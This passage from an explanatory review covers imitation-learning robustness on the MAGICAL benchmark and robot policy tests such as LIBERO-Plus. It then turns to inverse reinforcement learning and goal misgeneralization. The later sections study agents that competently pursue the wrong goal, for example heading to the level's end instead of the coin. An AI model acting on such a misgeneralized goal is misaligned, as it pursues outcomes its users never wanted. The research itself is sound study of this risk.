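Some individual scores changed more than the averages because gains and losses partly cancelled out. On MoveToRegion, pretraining raised the Colour score from 0.54 to between 0.97 and 1.00, but lowered the Layout score from 0.64 to between 0.44 and 0.52. The allocentric camera had a similar effect, but pretraining also raised the score with everything changed at once, from 0.28 to at least 0.42.

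On MatchRegions, the Colour score rose from 0.53 to between 0.66 and 0.71, about the same as in the demonstration scene. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because color determines which blocks are correct in that task. The gain is hard to explain because the random recordings came from the demonstration scene and so contained no new block colors. It is also hard to interpret because a robot can score fairly high on this task by pushing in blocks of every color. Layout scores stayed at 0.04 to 0.05.

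Chen and colleagues think pretraining helped so little because these methods mostly capture the most obvious differences between images and miss the fine details that often determine the right action. In CoinRun, a platform game in the same study, images that one pretrained network gave similar codes tended to come from moments with similar chances of success, but they did not tend to call for the same action. Pretraining might therefore help methods that learn a reward more than methods that copy actions. However, pretraining GAIL's classifier and policy made little overall difference, which gives some reason to doubt this.

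In 2024, Toyer also reported no benefit from building relations between objects into the policy's structure or from training objectives meant to ease transfer between settings. Toyer concluded that eight tasks were probably too few for multi-task learning and asked how one might create hundreds or thousands. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, could not reliably identify the objects in a MAGICAL scene, let alone infer what to do with them. That model is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models could do.

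### Robot policies trained at scale

Toyer thought it was more promising to pretrain on an enormous collection of recordings that includes tasks closely related to those of interest, then fine-tune on a small amount of task-specific data. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, are a large-scale attempt at something similar. Because the written instruction includes the goal, these models should have less to infer than a learner on MAGICAL.

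Many developers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A high score on LIBERO therefore has the same weakness as the imitation learning results from before 2020.

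*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, grouped by seven types of change. The table gives the paper's success rates for three models and later results for π0.5 from *ΔWAM* (2026). π0.5 is a stronger relative of π0, trained on more diverse data.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
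| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 58.8% | 85.6% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 85.7% |
| All altered versions | 15.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 85.7% |

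The newer model is much more robust, but the same model's results can vary a lot. *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of π0 that succeeded on 69.4 percent of the altered versions instead of 53.6 percent, mostly because it did far better with new camera positions and starting poses.

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on pairs of changes and found that it consistently did worse than it would have if the two changes had independent effects. For example, if one change alone leaves 80 percent of a policy's successes intact and another leaves 60 percent, independent effects would leave 48 percent when both are made.

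### Whether the large policies follow the instruction

A high score with reworded instructions is weak evidence that a model understands them, because a policy that ignores the instruction can score just as well. Fei and colleagues tested for this by leaving the instruction blank. On one group of LIBERO tasks, in which the robot picks up different objects, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed, so the model must have been able to choose its movements from the scene alone. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

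Zhou and colleagues found similar behavior in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In their examples, a robot told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reached for the usual spot even after they had removed the bottle. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. When they moved the objects to new positions, OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt on one group of tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent. The paper's abstract describes a collapse to 0.0 percent, which overstates π0.5's decline.

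These scores are much lower than the layout scores in LIBERO-Plus, probably because the two tests change different things. The LIBERO-Plus layout category includes scenes that only add objects and leave the target in place. Fei and colleagues found that several models handled these scenes well, but performance dropped sharply when the target moved.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such habits to the way large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each of which has little variety and looks quite different from the rest. A policy can link a task to incidental features of the recordings, such as the color of the objects. Toyer and colleagues had suspected much the same when their multi-task policies became more sensitive to color. More data may not break these links if each new dataset is as uniform as the old ones.

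More varied data helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with new camera positions, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with new starting poses. As with augmentation in MAGICAL, the gain was larger when the change affected the image but not the required movement. This approach also departs from MAGICAL's setup, which restricts demonstrations to one scene.

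The strongest recent results come from policies that did not need such varied demonstrations. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded on 96.75 percent of attempts on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training for the altered versions. The method in *ΔWAM* reached 87.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for Fast-WAM, the design it builds on.

That method addresses the weakness that Chen and colleagues identified. Like Fast-WAM, it trains a policy to predict future video as well as actions, but most of a video is background that the robot's actions don't affect. The method therefore makes eight slightly different versions of each demonstrated movement and uses a separate model to predict the video that would follow each one. The differences between these predictions show which parts of the scene respond to the robot, and training penalizes errors in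 those parts more heavily. The policy started from a general video generator and 100 hours of robot video, without the large-scale robot pretraining that some of its competitors had, so more robot data alone doesn't explain its success.

### What block-pushing can say about household robots

These findings partly answer the reviewer of Toyer and colleagues' paper who doubted that such artificial tasks were relevant to feeding a salamander. The most serious failure on MAGICAL, memorizing where things are, also appeared in much larger policies handling realistic objects, so simple shapes and small networks cannot fully explain it. A robot arm that reaches for a missing bottle makes the same kind of mistake as the MAGICAL robot that drove to where a block used to be.

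Other findings carry over less well. New colors badly disrupted BC and GAIL, but most of the larger policies coped with new lighting and backgrounds. Those tests differ somewhat from recoloring the objects that matter. The benefit of a camera that moves with the robot is also less clear. When the main camera was repositioned, adding a wrist camera raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 10.4 to 56.4 percent, but the wrist camera had not moved relative to the arm. With new object layouts, adding the wrist camera raised the success rate only from 69.9 to 74.2 percent.

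The reviewer's doubt about good scores remains, because LIBERO-Plus is also a simulation and mostly changes the surroundings of familiar tasks. Even there, the policy from *ΔWAM* fails about one attempt in eight.

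## Learning the goal instead of the actions: the link to value learning

The methods described so far mostly train a policy to map images directly to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, and the agent then looks for actions that score well on it. This is a form of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence such as their behavior, rather than being given a fixed objective.

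A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, trains a policy on it, compares the policy's behavior with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this requires a lot of computation because each round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

Learning the goal is attractive because a goal can stay the same when the actions needed to reach it change. In MoveToRegion, the goal is always to be inside the colored rectangle, but driving forward and to the left gets the agent there only in some scenes. An agent with the right reward function can plan a new route or find one by practicing. The simulated ant in Fu, Luo and Levine's experiment could not use its old gait without its front legs, but moving forward was still the right goal, and the ant could learn another way to do it.

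Toyer and colleagues designed the test variants to evaluate either a learned policy or a learned reward function. In their own experiments, however, they ran each trained policy in the test variants without any further training.

### Two goals that fit the same demonstrations

A learned reward helps only if it captures the right goal, but demonstrations can fit more than one goal. In MoveToCorner, the block starts in the bottom right corner, and the demonstrator pushes it to the top left. The goal could be "block in the top left corner" or "block on the opposite side from its start".

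The workspace is 2 units wide, so with the origin at its center, the top left corner is at (−1, 1). If b is the block's final position and b₀ is its starting position, these reward functions express the two goals:

R_corner = − distance from b to (−1, 1)

R_opposite = − distance from b to −b₀

In the demonstrations, b₀ is roughly (1, −1), so −b₀ is roughly (−1, 1) and the two functions agree. If the block started in the bottom left corner, R_corner would still reward moving it to the top left, but R_opposite would reward moving it to the top right. More demonstrations from the original starting position would not help distinguish the two functions.

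This is why Toyer and colleagues left out the Layout variant for this task. In the variants they kept, the block always starts near the bottom right corner. Jitter moves it by only about a tenth of a unit in each direction, and any final position within about 0.7 units of the top left corner earns a perfect score. A robot that pursued either goal skillfully would therefore get a perfect score in every variant. Leaving out Layout keeps the test fair, but we can't tell from a high score on MoveToCorner which goal the robot learned.

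The ambiguity is harmless as long as the block keeps starting in the same place. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a learner doesn't need the exact reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. For robust imitation learning, the plausible reward functions would have to lead to the same outcome in the new scenes too.

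### Why many rewards explain the same behavior

Ng and Russell analyzed this ambiguity in 2000, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to more kinds of planning and reward. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so every behavior is optimal, including the demonstrator's.

There are also many less trivial solutions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for them, for agents that get a bonus for keeping their behavior random. Leaving out the time index, it is

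r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × (average of ν over the possible next states)

Here π is the demonstrator's policy, γ is a discount on future rewards, and ν is any function that gives each state a number and is zero at the end of the attempt. Each choice of ν produces a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. This works because the formula subtracts ν for each new state at one step and adds it back at the next, so over an attempt only ν for the starting state remains, and the agent's actions cannot change that.

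If ν is zero everywhere, the reward is log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the demonstrator was more likely to take. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly but contains no goal beyond copying them. Other choices of ν can cause problems when the physics change, because the average over next states depends on how the original environment responds to actions. In a new environment the terms may no longer cancel, and rewards that used to produce the same behavior may produce different behavior.

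Researchers can narrow the choice of reward function with extra assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be much worse. This rules out a constant reward, but it would not identify the intended goal in MoveToCorner, where the demonstrator's advantage is the same under both goals. A demonstration from another starting position would distinguish the two.

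### Why GAIL's classifier is not a reusable reward

GAIL might seem to learn a reward function already, since its policy trains on the output of a classifier. But the classifier's job is to find differences between the robot and the demonstrator, and those differences disappear if training succeeds. For a given state and action, an ideal classifier would output

D = robot's frequency ÷ (robot's frequency + demonstrator's frequency)

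Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 in every state they visit and every action earns the same reward, −log(1/2) = 0.69, so a new robot could learn nothing from that reward. Earlier in training, the reward depends on the current policy's mistakes, because it penalizes whatever the policy does more often than the demonstrator.

Real classifiers are not ideal, so a saved one may still contain useful information about the task. But on MAGICAL, both the classifier and the policy are trained only on the demonstration scene.

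### Training a new robot with a learned reward

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, instead learned a reward function from videos and froze it before the new robot began to practice. They tested it on X-MAGICAL, a version of the benchmark they built with four different robot bodies. The task is to sweep three blocks into a pink zone at the top of the workspace. Three of the robots are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is round with a two-armed gripper. They need different strategies. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, while the gripper often has to move them one at a time and takes more than twice as long on average.

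Zakka and colleagues trained each robot with the true reward and recorded 1,000 successful attempts. They then held out one robot at a time and learned a reward from the other three robots' videos, which did not include the actions:

1. A neural network converts each video frame into a list of 32 numbers, which serves as its position in an abstract space.
2. The training program picks a frame from one video, finds the closest match in another video, and then finds the closest match to that back in the original video. It penalizes the network if this round trip ends at a different moment from where it began.
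3. To make the round trips work, the network has to place frames from the same stage of the task close together, whichever robot is in them.
4. The average position of all the final frames becomes the goal. The reward at any moment is the negative squared distance from the current frame to that goal, scaled to a convenient size.

The held-out robot then practiced with this reward, for 75,000 steps if it was the long stick and 500,000 if it was the short stick or the gripper. In five runs of each experiment, Zakka and colleagues found that robots needed less practice to learn the task with this reward than with other learned rewards. They also learned at least as efficiently as with the true reward, which counts only the blocks already in the zone. The learned reward gives credit for progress before a block reaches the zone.

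This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer a task to a robot that needs different movements. But the learner had a much easier problem than on MAGICAL. It had 3,000 videos with varied starting positions instead of ten recordings of one scene, and the new robot could practice at length. As on MoveToCorner, the goals "blocks in the pink zone" and "blocks at the top" would also have produced the same results, because the pink zone never moved.

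Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, changed the appearance of the scene as well as the robot. With the XIRL reward, the gripper's success rate was 0.35 and the long stick's was 0.56, so a learned reward can also depend too much on how the training scene looks. Their method, GraphIRL, reduces each image to boxes around the objects and the distances between them, then learns a reward in much the same way as XIRL. It raised the success rates to 0.58 for the gripper and 0.99 for the long stick.

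The boxes omit color and texture, which helps when those don't matter. On MatchRegions, they would also omit the colors that define the goal. GraphIRL is therefore robust partly because its designers knew what was irrelevant, whereas a learner on MAGICAL has to work that out from the demonstrations.

### Asking what a demonstration meant

Toyer and colleagues connect their benchmark to value learning when discussing its wider effects. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who argue that AI systems should infer their objectives from human behavior instead of taking them as fixed. This could avoid the harm of stubbornly pursuing a target that is easy to measure but wrong. Their example is an executive who maximizes quarterly profit when the shareholders want long-term profit.

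Shah describes a similar argument from *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, who also worked on MAGICAL. Current AI systems treat their objectives as certain even though people usually specify them imperfectly. A system that keeps learning its objective from human feedback might avoid this problem.

Better imitation learning could therefore produce systems that serve people's goals better, but Toyer and colleagues point out that an imitator cannot ask for clarification when a demonstration is ambiguous. A person unsure about MoveToCorner could ask, "Do you always want it in this corner?"

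Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed in 2016, allows for this kind of exchange. It models the human and the robot as players in a game who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, so the robot does better if it finds out what the human wants, and the human does better by helping.

The human and the robot can communicate without words. The human might start the block somewhere else and push it to the top left again, because this would show the robot more than repeating the original demonstration. The robot might begin pushing the block toward one corner and watch whether the human objects, but it would have a reason to check only if it had considered more than one possible goal.

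*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes other algorithms that decide when to request more information. They keep a probability for each possible reward function and request information about the states where the best action is least certain. On MoveToCorner, such an algorithm should request information about states where a block starts in another corner.

MAGICAL has no way to score a learner's ability to get help from an expert. A reviewer of Toyer and colleagues' paper raised this problem, giving the example of DAgger, a method in which the expert supplies the right action for situations the learner gets into. The reviewer considered the omission understandable, because methods can get help from an expert in so many ways that a fair comparison is hard to design. One option would be to penalize each question, so that an algorithm has to weigh the penalty for asking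 against the harm of a mistake.

BASALT, a later competition that Shah helped design, avoids the problem by judging only the finished agents. Competitors can use any training method, including learning from human feedback. The tasks are set in the video game Minecraft, and one is to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. People compare pairs of agents and decide which did better. Unlike MAGICAL, BASALT has no automatic scoring and no separate test for each kind of change.

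### Lack of skill or the wrong goal

A low score on MAGICAL can mean that the robot lacks the skill to act in the new scene, or that it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization, a term that Langosco et al. and Shah et al. established in 2022. It is the more worrying of the two in a powerful system, because a robot with the wrong goal can use its abilities to achieve something nobody wanted, whereas one that freezes does little damage.

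Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun and rewarded it only for collecting a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it tended to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one perfectly.

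*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this can happen. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 percent of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

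Their remedy is to keep choosing the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these will be mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that an idealized version of this method prevents the failure. In their experiments, current versions reduced the failure but did not always eliminate it. But the method needs a reliable reward in the unusual mazes. A learner on MAGICAL has no such reward, and its demonstrations of MoveToCorner never include a starting state that would distinguish the two goals.

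### Which failure the MAGICAL robots showed

Most of the failures that Toyer and colleagues observed, such as the repeated arc on FixColour and the spinning on MoveToRegion, look more like a lack of skill than a wrong goal, because the robots were not adapting their movements to any goal. A robot that drove past a slightly shifted block may have had the right goal but poor aim. Freezing in front of a new color could come from either a lack of skill or a wrong goal.

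GAIL's score of 0.31 on MatchRegions with new colors is the best candidate for goal misgeneralization, because the robot was good at collecting blocks in the demonstration scene. Suppose the goal region was red in the demonstrations and is blue in the test. Researchers could score each attempt twice, once with blue blocks as the targets and once with red. A low score for blue and a high score for red would suggest that the robot had learned to collect red blocks. If both scores were low, they could check whether it had fetched whatever was in the old positions. If it hadn't, lack of skill would be the more likely explanation.

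Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more systematic test. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Some trained on one object, such as a red cross, and others on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colors or shapes the agent had never seen. They ran 100 attempts for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

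To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the choices as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences in situations their training had left open, as one would expect from goals but not from random errors.

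Shape generally influenced these preferences more than color did. On MAGICAL, new colors hurt performance more than new shapes did, but the results don't necessarily conflict. The mazes tested which object an agent would choose, while the Colour variant tested whether a policy still worked. Agents that trained on two objects also kept preferences from the first stage after the second. A robot policy pretrained on other tasks might also keep old goals that its latest demonstrations don't reveal.

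A similar test would be easy to build for MoveToRegion. Researchers could put a rectangle of the original color in a new place and a rectangle of a new color in the original place. A robot that reliably drove to one of them would reveal whether it was following color or position, and one that reached neither would probably lack the skill. The existing variants contain only one rectangle because Toyer and colleagues wanted the goal to be unambiguous. That makes the scores fair, but it removes the choice that would show which goal the robot had learned.

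### From colored blocks to human values

Even a robot that passed such tests would have learned goals far simpler than human values. Every MAGICAL task has a formula that scores the final positions of the robot and a few objects. The demonstrators knew exactly what the goal was and chose scenes that made it easy to see. People's values often conflict, differ between people, and are hard to state even for those who hold them.

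People also act against their own goals, which makes their behavior worse evidence of those goals than a careful demonstration. An AI system watching the executive in Toyer and colleagues' example would see someone working hard to raise quarterly profit. If it assumed this behavior was close to optimal, it would probably infer that quarterly profit was the goal.
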